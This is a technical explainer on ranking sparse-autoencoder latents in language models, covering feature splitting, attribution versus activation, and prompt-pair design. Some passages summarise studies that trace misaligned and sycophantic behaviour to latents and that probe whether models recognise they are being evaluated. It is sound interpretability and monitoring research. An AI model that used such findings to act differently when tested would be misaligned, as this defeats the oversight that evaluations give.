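The effect on the difference score is simple to calculate. Suppose a broad latent fires at strength $m$ on every positive prompt and on no negative prompt, so that its score is $m$. If the dictionary instead has several narrower latents, and latent $j$ fires at the same strength on a share $q_j$ of the positive prompts, then

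$$\Delta_j = q_j\,m, \qquad \sum_j \Delta_j = m$$

The narrower latents together have the same score as the broad one, but a ranking lists them separately. The next table shows the result for equal shares and $m = 6$.

| Latents that share the concept (illustration, invented numbers) | Difference score of each | Cohen's d of each | AUC of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | no upper limit | 1.00 |
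| 2 | 3.0 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

A cue latent with a score of 2 would rank below the single latent but above all eleven narrower ones. All eleven would also fall below the minimum AUC of 0.6 that Ma and colleagues required. Larger dictionaries don't always make a search harder in this way, since cue latents can split too.

In practice, the shares are rarely equal, and they depend on the prompts. If half of a searcher's positive prompts about San Francisco mention the Golden Gate Bridge, a latent for the bridge gets half of the total score. It may rank first while latents for the city's other landmarks and neighborhoods fall below the cutoff, and the searcher could easily mistake this one part of the concept for the whole.

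Danilov and colleagues looked for latents characteristic of a position in the conversation, such as the tokens between the user's turn and the model's. Keeping only latents that fire there in almost every sample could miss concepts that are split among several latents. They assumed that a typical concept is split among 2.5 latents, each firing on about 1/2.5 of the samples, so they lowered the threshold to 40%.

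The figure of 2.5 is a rough guess. Nobody had measured splitting in the dictionary used, and measurements on other dictionaries gave averages of about 1.5 to 3. The rule also assumes that a concept splits into roughly equal parts, so it would miss the smaller part of a concept split 70 to 30. It would also miss all three parts of a concept split equally into thirds.

Splitting also affects other kinds of score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores latents from the model's weights, without running any prompts, and calculates that each part of a split concept gets only a fraction of the score a single latent would get. Removing one latent at a time has a similar weakness. Danilov and colleagues found in a preliminary check that this rarely changed a behavior they knew the latent was tied to. Other latents with similar roles were still active, and the model could recover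 the information from other tokens.

### Searching among a latent's neighbors

Latents that share a concept often have similar directions, so a searcher who has found one can look for others nearby. Templeton and colleagues measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio were near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, while latents for Lake Tahoe and for tourist attractions in other countries were further away. This search needs no prompts beyond those that found the first latent, so it can find latents that the positive prompts never activated.

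Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, used neighbors to choose groups of latents for steering. They first tested the usual approach of taking the top latents from a ranking. They ranked latents separately by difference in mean activation, difference in firing frequency, a combination of the two, and mutual information. For each ranking, they steered with the top 100 latents together, then the top 200, and so on up to 1,500. The three tasks were making text less toxic, making it more positive, and making a model rely on information in its prompt instead of its own memory.

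As the steering group grew, success generally rose quickly at first and then leveled off or fell, and it didn't keep improving under any ranking. A generous cutoff therefore does more harm in group steering than in reading. An irrelevant latent on a reading list only wastes the reader's time, but in a steering group it also pushes the model in an irrelevant direction.

Liu and colleagues then kept the group size at 100 and tried 32 mixtures, each containing the top 50 latents and another 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some mixtures steered better than the plain top 100, but the best of 32 noisy results would probably do so even if all the groups were equally good. Still, the result suggests that latents somewhat below the cutoff can be as useful as those just above it.

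Their own method starts with a pool twice as large as the final group. It goes down the ranking and adds each latent along with its nearest neighbors from the pool, until the group is full. Neighbors with less similar directions get less weight. A group of 100 can include latents down to rank 200, but the method can't recover a target at rank 5,000.

Adding neighbors raised the success rate modestly, by 0.02 to 4.50 percentage points across two models, four rankings and three tasks. The median gain was about 1.2 points, and nine of the 24 gains were below one point. The largest gain, from 80.80% to 85.30%, came from the difference in means on the toxicity task with Llama 2 7B. This gain is hard to interpret because the paper's appendix attributes the ranking's unusually high scores on that task to the model collapsing into meaningless text, which a toxicity filter would accept. The researchers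 kept the group at 100 latents here to limit this problem, and fluency scores hardly changed when they added neighbors, so some of the gain may be real. On the same task with Gemma 2 2B, the difference in means gained only 0.02 points.

A control experiment gives better evidence that similarity is useful. On the toxicity task with Gemma, replacing the neighbors with random latents from the same pool lowered success by 2.0 to 6.1 points. Taking ten times as many latents from the ranking was also worse than the original selection, by 1.4 to 3.3 points.

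Neighbors still need checking. In the paper's examples, a latent for strong frustration or anger has a neighbor for profanity with a cosine similarity of only 0.20, while a latent for medical test results has a neighbor for punctuation marks at 0.44. Judging by the labels, which may be wrong, the pair with the higher similarity is less related.

### The Kobe Bryant prompt

A latent can strongly affect a model's answer and still activate too weakly to rank highly. In the best-known example, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the incomplete sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To answer "Sacramento", the model has to connect Bryant with the Los Angeles Lakers, the team with California, and California with its capital.

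The researchers measured each latent's effect by ablation. They set the latent to zero at one token, ran the rest of the forward pass, and recorded how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed. The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which together cover the steps a person would expect.

The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation across the prompt, the California latent 97th, and the Los Angeles latent, which responds to the city's telephone area codes, 162nd. A searcher who read only the 50 most active latents would have missed all three. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. The researchers then ranked the latents by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of the ablation effect. Eight of the top ten by attribution were among the ten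 with the largest ablation effects.

They also checked whether attribution just picks out everything associated with Bryant. They changed the sentence so that the correct completion was his team's biggest rival, the Boston Celtics. The latents for Bryant and the Lakers again had the largest effects, followed by latents for rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles latents now had little effect, as expected if the method tracks what this particular answer requires.

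The example is weaker evidence about difference scores than the ranks suggest, because the search used one prompt and no negatives. Latents for punctuation, common words and the general form of the sentence could rank above the Lakers latent. Using the same wording about Larry Bird, who played for Boston, as a negative prompt would have removed many of these and probably moved the Lakers and California latents up. It would also have removed most of the score of the latent for capital cities, because the answer to both prompts is a capital, even though that latent had one of the five largest effects.

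Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other alternatives to "Sacramento", both attribution and ablation sometimes favored latents for trivia questions or for geographical locations in general. On some other prompts, the latents they found mostly reflected the input or the output and did not show the intermediate steps.

### How attribution works

Ablation needs a separate run of the model for every latent and token, so nobody can apply it to millions of latents on many prompts. Attribution replaces all those runs with one backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient of an output with respect to the model's activations. For one token with activation vector $x$, Templeton and colleagues compute

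$$A_i = f_i(x)\;\, d_i \cdot \nabla_x\!\left(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score for a possible next token, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient is the rate at which the preference for "Sacramento" changes with $x$. Its dot product with $d_i$ is the rate of change along the latent's direction, and multiplying that rate by the activation $f_i(x)$ estimates the latent's contribution.

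In an invented example, one latent fires at 5 and the preference rises by 0.3 per unit of its activation, while another fires at 40 and the preference rises by only 0.01 per unit. Their attributions are 1.5 and 0.4, so the latent with the lower activation ranks first by attribution. In the same way, a latent could rank 97th by activation and still have one of the largest effects.

Ranking needs both the gradient and the activation. The gradient alone finds latents that could change the output, including many that are inactive. In a vision model, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compared gradient-only selection with selection that also used activation, and found that the gradient alone mostly picked latents absent from the image's representation. These latents can't explain what the model did with that image, though they may still be good for steering.

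Attribution assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the latent's activation falls to zero, so it can be badly wrong when the output has levelled off. Suppose an output probability follows the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and a latent contributes all of $z = 6$. Removing the latent would cut the probability from 0.998 to 0.5. But the curve has a slope of only about 0.0025 at $z = 6$, so the attribution estimate is a fall of 0.015, which is too low by a factor of more than 30. Templeton and colleagues found that attribution was a good but imperfect approximation for the latents in their case studies, with a correlation of 0.8 between attribution and ablation effects.

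Guo and colleagues compared attribution with other rankings on four models and eleven tasks, such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. They used each ranking to choose up to ten latents per task on some prompts, then measured the effect of removing those latents on other prompts. In most combinations of model and task, removing the latents chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than removing those chosen by difference in class means. Attribution had an advantage because it estimates the effect that the test measured, but the test is still relevant for a searcher who wants latents that affect the output.

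Attribution was less reliable for strong steering. When Guo and colleagues steered latents to five times their maximum observed activation, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most of them. A high attribution is therefore a reason to test a latent, but the ranking still needs a cutoff.

### OpenAI's revised search

OpenAI's researchers later replaced activation differences with attribution in the first step of their search. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025) that the latents with the largest activation differences may not cause the behavior, so the original search could miss the most important ones. The original search also required two closely related models, one with the behavior and one without.

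The revised search uses a single model that sometimes misbehaves. The researchers sample two completions of the same prompt, one with the behavior and one without. For latent $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt, the attribution for a completion is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

The gradient $g_t$ measures how the model's loss on the completion changes with the activation vector $x_t$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over many prompts. The formula has a minus sign because the loss is lower when the model assigns the completion a higher probability. A latent gets a high attribution if its direction makes the completion more likely and is more strongly present in $x_t$ than in $\bar{x}$.

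Unlike the formula for the Kobe Bryant prompt, this one compares the activation with an average instead of zero and leaves out the SAE's encoder. It measures how far $x_t$ extends along the latent's direction, so a latent that the encoder would leave at zero can still get a score.

The researchers average $\delta_{i,t}$ over the tokens of the prompt and subtract the result for the ordinary completion from the result for the misaligned one. Since the model reads the same prompt before writing either completion, $x_t$ is the same for both. Only the gradients differ, and with $g'_t$ for the ordinary completion the difference is

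$$-\,\big((g_t - g'_t) \cdot d_i\big)\,\big((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

An activation difference score on these tokens would be exactly zero for every latent. Attribution can still rank the latents, and differences in wording between prompts can't affect it, though differences in wording between completions can. If the misaligned completions use more insults, for example, latents that make insults more likely will get a higher attribution.

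Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the search on two models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and misbehaved more broadly as a result. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They collected 35 pairs of completions from the first model and 148 from the second. For each, they compared the top 100 latents by attribution difference with the top 100 by activation difference between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one. They then steered with every latent on either list and had GPT-5 grade the new completions.

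In both cases, the attribution list had more latents that could steer the misaligned model away from the behavior or the well-behaved model towards it, and the average change in behavior was larger. The same latent ranked first by attribution for both models, and it produced each behavior more strongly than any other latent on either list. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

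The researchers call one latent "provocative". The texts that activate it most are long political arguments, but steering with it makes the model aggressive and inflammatory. Someone who read only those texts might have labeled it "political commentary".

The two lists differ in both scoring method and contrast. The activation list compares two models, while the attribution list compares two kinds of completion from one model. Fine-tuning changes many things besides the behavior, including how a model writes about health, and latents that reflect any of these changes can appear in the activation list. Comparing completions from one model excludes such changes regardless of the scoring method. Some of the attribution list's advantage may therefore come from the better contrast rather than from attribution. The researchers could have separated the two effects by ranking latents by activation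 difference on the tokens of the paired completions. Guo and colleagues used the same model and prompts for every ranking, and their results suggest that attribution itself helps, although their tasks had short, fixed answers.

### Detecting a concept and driving an output

The provocative latent is an extreme case of a common mismatch between what activates a latent and what the latent does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*.

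They first used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each latent's direction most directly promotes. This technique multiplies the direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation vector into token scores. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on its list. For example, a latent that fires on the word "primary" and also promotes "primary" has a high input score.

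The output score measures what happens when the researchers strengthen the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They take the token on the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its rank among all possible next tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the latent strengthened minus $P$ without the change. It is close to 1 if strengthening the latent makes one of its tokens almost certain to come next.

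The researchers scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Few latents had high scores of both kinds. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, while latents in between scored low on both. Two of the paper's examples show the contrast:

| Latent | Input score | Output score | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Primary", layer 8 | 0.822 | 0.000005 | Nothing relevant at moderate strength, then "school" over and over |
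| "Hair", layer 22 | 0 | 0.808 | Fluent text about a girl's hair |

The "primary" latent represents a word already in the text. It makes the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary", so "school" comes next. The "hair" latent makes the model write about hair, but words for hair are not among the tokens that activate it most. It presumably fires earlier, where such a word is likely to come next. A search that measures activations only at the word "hair" could give this latent a score of zero, and in that case no cutoff would be deep enough to find it reliably.

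Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose latents for steering. They report that removing latents with low output scores improved SAE steering on a benchmark of 500 concepts by a factor of two to three, compared with the benchmark's published scores. When they reran the benchmark without filtering, their scores were higher than the published ones, at 0.293 for layer 20 and 0.387 for layer 31. Filtering raised these to 0.546 and 0.470, improvements of 86% and 21%. The output score therefore helps to choose latents for steering, but the improvement is probably smaller than the reported factor of two to three.

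Both scores depend on the list of promoted tokens, so they suit latents for words better than latents for abstract concepts. A latent for deception might fire on the last word of many different lies and promote no particular word. It would score low on both, which may partly explain why so many latents in the middle layers did. A low input score therefore doesn't show that a latent detects nothing.

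The purpose of a search determines how much it matters if the search misses the latents that drive an output. A researcher who wants to monitor text for medical advice needs a latent that fires reliably on medical advice. It matters little whether that latent affects what the model writes, or whether the search missed another latent that makes the model give such advice. Ranking by activation difference suits this purpose if the prompts are good.

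Missing such a latent matters far more if the researcher wants to explain or change a behavior. Someone who removes a latent that only detects deceptive text may find that the model still deceives, and wrongly conclude that no latent controls the behavior. Attribution and steering are better guides than activation for this purpose.

Attribution can also miss latents, because it measures their effect on a particular output. A model might represent a user's claim as false and still agree with it. If the latent for false claims had no influence on the reply, its attribution would be close to zero, even though it could be the latent a researcher wants for monitoring. Also ranking the dictionary's latents by their activation difference between prompts with false claims and prompts with true ones could find it.

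## Designing prompt pairs

The earlier comparison of scores showed that no formula can distinguish a concept latent from a cue latent if the cue is in every positive prompt and no negative one. Suppose one latent fires at strength 5 on the concept and another at strength 9 on the cue. Their difference scores are 5 and 9, but the data would look the same if the first latent responded to the cue and the second to the concept. The searcher therefore needs prompts in which the concept appears without the cue, or the cue without the concept.

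Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, give a formal version of this requirement. They study pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts at once. Let $V$ be the set of concepts that ever change within a pair, and let $S$ be the set that changes in one particular kind of pair. One condition of their proof is that for every concept $k$ in $V$,

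$$\bigcup_{S \,:\, k \notin S} S = V \setminus \{k\}$$

For any two concepts A and B, at least one prompt pair must change B while keeping A the same. For example, the prompts might describe spectacle frames that vary in color, texture and shape. If some pairs change color and texture, some texture and shape, and some color and shape, the condition holds, even though every pair changes two things. The condition fails if color and texture always change together, however many pairs there are.

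Their guarantee applies to autoencoders that learn from the differences between paired texts. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may already have separate latents for color and texture, because its training text was more varied. The pairs would still not show which latent represented color and which represented texture.

Ready-made datasets often fail to separate a concept from its cues. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined the single latent that best predicted the labels in each dataset, and some of these latents appeared unrelated to what the labels meant.

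### Crossing the concept with the cue

Weakening the link between concept and cue helps only gradually. If the cue appears in a fraction $q^+$ of the positive prompts and $q^-$ of the negative prompts, the cue latent scores $9(q^+ - q^-)$. The concept latent outscores it only when the imbalance $q^+ - q^-$ is below 5/9, or about 56 percentage points.

| Positives with the cue (illustration, invented numbers) | Negatives with the cue | Score of concept latent | Score of cue latent |
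|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5 | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 5 | 7.2 |
| 75% | 25% | 5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 0 |

Removing the cue from a tenth of the positives therefore helps little. It helps more with scores that ignore activation strength. If the cue appears in 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, the cue latent has an AUC of 0.90, while a perfect concept latent has 1.00. But a concept latent that misses more than a fifth of the positives would still score below the cue latent.

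The last row of the table is a crossed design. The searcher writes equal numbers of four kinds of prompt: with both concept and cue, with the concept only, with the cue only, and with neither. If $\bar a_{11}$, $\bar a_{10}$, $\bar a_{01}$ and $\bar a_{00}$ are a latent's mean activations on these four groups, in that order, the effect of the concept is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\bar a_{11} - \bar a_{01}) + (\bar a_{10} - \bar a_{00})\big]$$

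The first difference compares prompts that all have the cue, and the second compares prompts that all lack it.

| Latent (illustration, invented numbers) | Both | Concept only | Cue only | Neither | Effect of concept | Effect of cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Cue | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Concept with its cue | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The third latent fires only when the concept appears with its usual cue. Averaging the two differences still gives it a respectable score of 4, while ranking by the lower difference would give it zero. The better method depends on whether the searcher wants such latents. Some of the cue-driven reasoning latents that Ma and colleagues tested may be of this kind.

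The four groups need not be the same size, as long as the searcher averages within each group first. With 90 positives that have the cue and 10 that lack it, and the reverse for the negatives, the cue latent still has an effect of zero. But unequal groups make the estimate less precise. If activations are equally variable in every group, its standard error is about 1.7 times what it would be with 50 prompts in each group, because half of the estimate depends on the two groups of ten.

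Crossing controls only for the cues the searcher has thought of, and each additional cue doubles the number of groups, so crossing five cues with the target concept would need 64 groups.

### Test questions and ordinary requests

A search for "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, shows how much a crossed design can change a result. Test prompts usually look like benchmark questions, with numbered options and a fixed layout, while ordinary requests look like chat. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) crossed format with context to produce four groups of prompts, then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Devbunova trained one probe on only benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, and a second on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

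| Group | Intended context | Probe trained on two groups | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First turns from a dialogue test | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe was responding to the benchmark's rigid template rather than its formal academic tone. Rewriting chat requests in that tone, without the template, had almost no effect on the probe.

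The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Every deployment prompt came from one collection of chats, and every evaluation prompt came from one of four test datasets, so the source of the text still coincided with the context. A language model had also rewritten all of the benchmark-style deployment prompts but none of the real benchmark questions, which gave the probe another possible cue. Some prompts were opening turns of dialogues, which look little like tests by themselves, and Devbunova calls this group a proxy. A probe that classifies all of these opening turns as evaluation may well have learned to recognise the dataset.

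Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused these prompts to test whether models can classify them as evaluation or deployment. Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts and 0.508, close to chance, on the crossed set. The best model on the crossed set reached only 0.622. In a small SAE experiment on Gemma 3 1B, they ranked latents by difference in mean activation, and most of the top ones were formatting latents. No latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's direction. The concept may be spread over many latents in that dictionary, or the probe's direction may partly reflect format.

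### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in a single word or phrase. For a separate experiment on changing a model's behavior, Delisle and Tan built 32,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement from ten sentence templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractor words. In a phrase such as "the key near the cabinet", changing "key" to "keys" changes the correct next verb from "is" to "are". Changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" is a control because it also makes a noun plural but doesn't change the verb.

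The same design would work for a search. A latent for plural nouns would respond to both the main change and the control change, whereas a latent for subject number would respond only to the main change. Subtracting the control's difference score from the main one would leave the subject-number latent. Both prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at the same positions. The researchers used different templates and words for selecting latents and for testing them.

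Pairing also makes the score more precise. If a latent's activations have variance $\sigma^2$ in each set, and the two members of a pair have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference score over $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, 20 pairs are as informative as 100 positive and 100 negative prompts that have nothing to do with each other.

The drawback of minimal pairs is that the changed word alone reveals which set a prompt belongs to. If every pair swaps "honest" for "dishonest", latents that detect these words separate the sets as well as any latent for honesty. Delisle and Tan reduce this problem for grammar, where the possible changes are easy to list, by using 40 subject words. Deception and planning have no comparable list of words to swap, and rewriting whole sentences loses much of the control that minimal pairs provide.

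### Negatives on the same topic

A looser kind of pair keeps only the topic fixed. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of how interpretable an SAE's latents are, compares activations on two contrasting stories about one subject. For part of their training data in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) generated two answers to the same question, one with a trait such as cheerfulness or overconfidence and one neutral. Cheerful answers probably still contain more exclamation marks than neutral ones, so this design controls for topic but not for the trait's usual cues.

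Closely matched negatives can even do harm. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of negative for labelling latents in vision models. They gave a vision-language model images that strongly activated a latent, usually along with some negatives, and had it write a label. They then measured how well the label predicted which new images would activate the latent. The table gives the F1 scores, in percent.

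| Negative images | Synthetic faces | Tissue samples | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Most similar real images (two methods) | 58.6–59.7 | 63.4–64.1 | 61.7–61.8 |
| Generated images without the concept | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Generated counterparts worked best for faces, where a concept is often something a generator can remove, such as glasses. They did worse than random negatives for tissue and satellite images, where concepts often fill the whole picture and it is unclear what should replace them, as with an image of open water. Using the most similar real images as negatives did worse than using no negatives on every dataset. Meissen and colleagues take this as a sign that real images differing in only one concept are rare.

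These results concern labelling latents rather than finding them, and they involve images. They still suggest that a search for a diffuse property, such as a legal tone, may work better with varied negatives than with forced attempts at an exact counterpart.

### Paraphrases and the number of prompts

Wording each case in several ways keeps the search from picking out latents that respond to one phrase rather than to the concept. Lee (2026) wrote 17 families of statements about contradictions and paradoxes for *When Language Describes the Impossible*. Each family has an original statement, three rewordings and a coherent control on the same subject. For example, the control for a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle is a square drawn inside a circle.

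Lee trained probes on Gemma 3 4B to separate coherent statements from the rest. He always held out whole families for testing, because a probe could otherwise succeed by recognising a reworded version of a paradox from its training set. The probe on the best layer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, while classifiers based on words or length reached at most 0.54.

Lee points out that one confound remains. All the coherent statements are controls and all the others are target statements, so any habit in how Lee wrote controls would coincide with coherence.

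Rewordings also add less information than their number suggests. With $m$ versions of each case, and a correlation of $\rho$ between a latent's activations on versions of one case, $n$ prompts are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.8 (an assumed value), Lee's 68 incoherent statements, four for each family, are worth about 20. Lee also looked for SAE latents that were selective for each type of statement, and one fired on 9% of the paradoxes and on nothing else. That is three statements out of 32, which could all be versions of one paradox. A searcher with time to write 100 more prompts should usually spend it on new cases.

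### Length and token position

Matching prompts by length removes errors from averaging over different numbers of tokens, but it changes the sample. Devbunova's chat requests had a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the benchmark questions. She divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of chat requests from each band, which left 1,076 prompts in each group. The matched chat group over-represents long requests, which may be about different subjects than short ones. Padding short prompts would avoid this, though the padding could itself become a cue.

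Matching prompts by character count doesn't guarantee equal token counts, and prompts that match for one model may not match for another. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared famous and invented names in four Polish language models that use two different tokenizers. For cities, token count separated famous from invented names with an AUC of 0.637 under one tokenizer and 0.494 under the other. A few large cities had single-token names, which no invented name could match.

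If the search uses activations from a single position, the words around that position should also match on both sides of the contrast. If it uses the last token of prompts with different endings, for example, latents for those endings also show a difference. Brzezinka put every name of a given type into the same question, so that prompts differed only in the name.

### Prompts written by a language model

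Language models can write thousands of pairs quickly, but the way they generate the text can introduce artifacts. When Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 turn chat requests into benchmark questions, some of the rewrites also contained an answer, for example in a field the model had filled in. The first probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before she removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. The leaked answers had hidden most of the remaining format effect. In a search for latents, any latent that activates on stated answers would have scored high because of them.

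A model told to write a deceptive message may reuse the same few plots and phrases. Researchers can have the same model write or rewrite both sets of prompts, so that its habits appear in both, and then run a text classifier on the result. Neither step removes habits that appear only when the model writes about the concept.

### Pairs that match too closely

Epidemiologists call excessive matching overmatching. In a case-control study, researchers compare people who have a disease with people who don't, and ask whether the first group was more exposed to a suspected cause. *Thrombosis after Travel* discusses a study of blood clots in which the controls were the patients' partners. Partners tend to travel together, so a patient and control will often have the same travel history. Only pairs with different histories provide evidence about the effect of travel. If half of all people travelled,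 and partners travelled independently, about 50 of 100 couples would have different histories. If both partners had the same history in 90% of couples, only 10 would.

*Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* explains that matching on something related to the exposure biases the estimated effect towards zero, and that a closer relation produces a larger bias. An appropriate analysis can correct this bias, as it did in the travel study, but it can't restore the information lost when both members of nearly every matched pair have the same exposure. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhea in Kenya, describes this problem.

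Closely matched prompt pairs can still mislead a search, because the closer the match, the more the ranking depends on whatever small differences are left. Suppose a searcher looking for an anger latent has a model rewrite furious complaints to be slightly calmer while keeping everything else the same. If the anger disappears in only a tenth of the pairs, a latent that fires on anger at strength 5 has a mean difference of 0.5. If the exclamation marks disappear in every pair, a latent that fires on them at strength 2 has a mean difference of 2 and ranks higher. (These numbers are invented.)

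The searcher can check the pairs by showing people the two prompts from each pair in random order and asking which has more of the concept. If they do little better than chance, the pairs are too similar. The searcher can also compare the latent rankings from two sets of negatives, one closely matched and one on unrelated topics. A latent that ranks highly only against the unrelated set is worth inspecting, because it may respond just to the topic, or it may be a target latent that the closely matched negatives also activate, which cancels the difference.

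### Mentioning a concept and being in a state

Some concepts, such as uncertainty, can describe either the text or the model that processes it. "The witness was not sure what she had seen" mentions uncertainty, but the model may process it without being uncertain. The model may, however, be uncertain how to answer a question about an obscure village, even though the question doesn't mention uncertainty. If a searcher wants to detect when a model is uncertain but uses only stories about unsure people as positive prompts, they will likely find a latent for the topic of uncertainty instead.

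In one case, the same latent was related both to a model's uncertainty and to text that mentions uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues compared questions that Gemma 2B's chat version answered correctly with those it answered wrongly, leaving out refusals. They read activations after the question and before the answer. The latent that best separated the two groups across types of question had an AUC of 0.73 on test data. In general web text, it fired most strongly on statements that something was unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire or a patient's condition. A search using prompts about missing information might have found it too, but the same overlap isn't guaranteed for other states. Using easy and hard questions, each with and without talk of uncertainty, would separate the effect of the state from the effect of mentioning it.

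Sorting prompts by the model's behavior gets closer to the state but gives less control over the prompts. Lee also trained probes to predict Gemma's verdict instead of the correct label. These reached 0.92, but the model had called only 12 of the 85 statements coherent, so one side of the comparison was very small. Those 12 may also differ from the others in unplanned ways.

### Known and unknown names

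Ferrando and colleagues' main search, published at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), is among the best examples of a design that worked. They took 34,734 players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Gemma 2 models for facts about each. They labeled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. The labels are therefore based on what the model can recall rather than on a person's guess about how famous the name is.

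They ranked latents by their lowest difference in firing frequency across the four types. Taking the lowest value works like a crossed design. Words about basketball may accompany known players but not known songs, so a basketball latent would score close to zero on songs. An average would be more lenient, since a latent with differences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.7 and would rank above one with 0.6 on every type, whereas the minimum ranks the second latent higher. They also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens, which removed those that respond to much else besides names.

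The search found one latent for known names and one for unknown names in each model. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name latent fires on "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-name latent on "Michael Joordan". The researchers then tested the latents on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. Depending on the model, the unknown-name latents fired on 53% to 76% of the titles and the known-name latents on 6% to 22%. The unknown-name latents fired more often, as expected, but in both Gemma models they missed almost half of the titles. Some new songs may reuse familiar phrases as titles.

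The researchers also tested the latents by steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names of each type. Strengthening the unknown-name latent made the model refuse almost every time for all four types, while strengthening random latents did not. Removing the latent's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama, strengthening the known-name latent did not reduce refusals. The dictionaries for Gemma came from the base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse, so these latents were useful well beyond the prompts used to select them.

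### What else varies with being known

Names that a model knows are more common in its training data than other names, their last tokens are easier to predict from the first ones, and their spelling is more likely to be familiar. To test predictability, Ferrando and colleagues used general web text to measure the correlation between each latent's activation and the probability that the model had given to the current token. The highest correlation was 0.067, which they consider negligible.

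That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the latent in question, Gemma 2 2B's known-name latent, fires on only 0.6% of tokens. If a latent is simply on or off, and fires on a share $p$ of tokens, its correlation with any other quantity is

$$r = D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $D$ is the difference between the quantity's average when the latent is on and when it is off, in standard deviations. With $p = 0.006$, a correlation of 0.067 means a difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations. Tokens on which this latent fires thus seem to be considerably more predictable than average. One would expect this of a latent that tracks known names, so it doesn't refute the interpretation, but the test does not rule out predictability as part of what the latent responds to. For the unknown-name latent in the same model, the correlation was zero.

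How common a name is remains the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Brzezinka's study distinguishes it from invented spelling by including a third group of real but obscure names. The study measured how concentrated activations were across neurons, without using an SAE. This measure separated famous from obscure names with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00, so invented spelling was not the main cause. Question wording also mattered. Probes trained on "who is" questions about people sometimes did worse on "what is" questions about cities, and using the same wording for both brought their AUC on cities back to at least 0.999.

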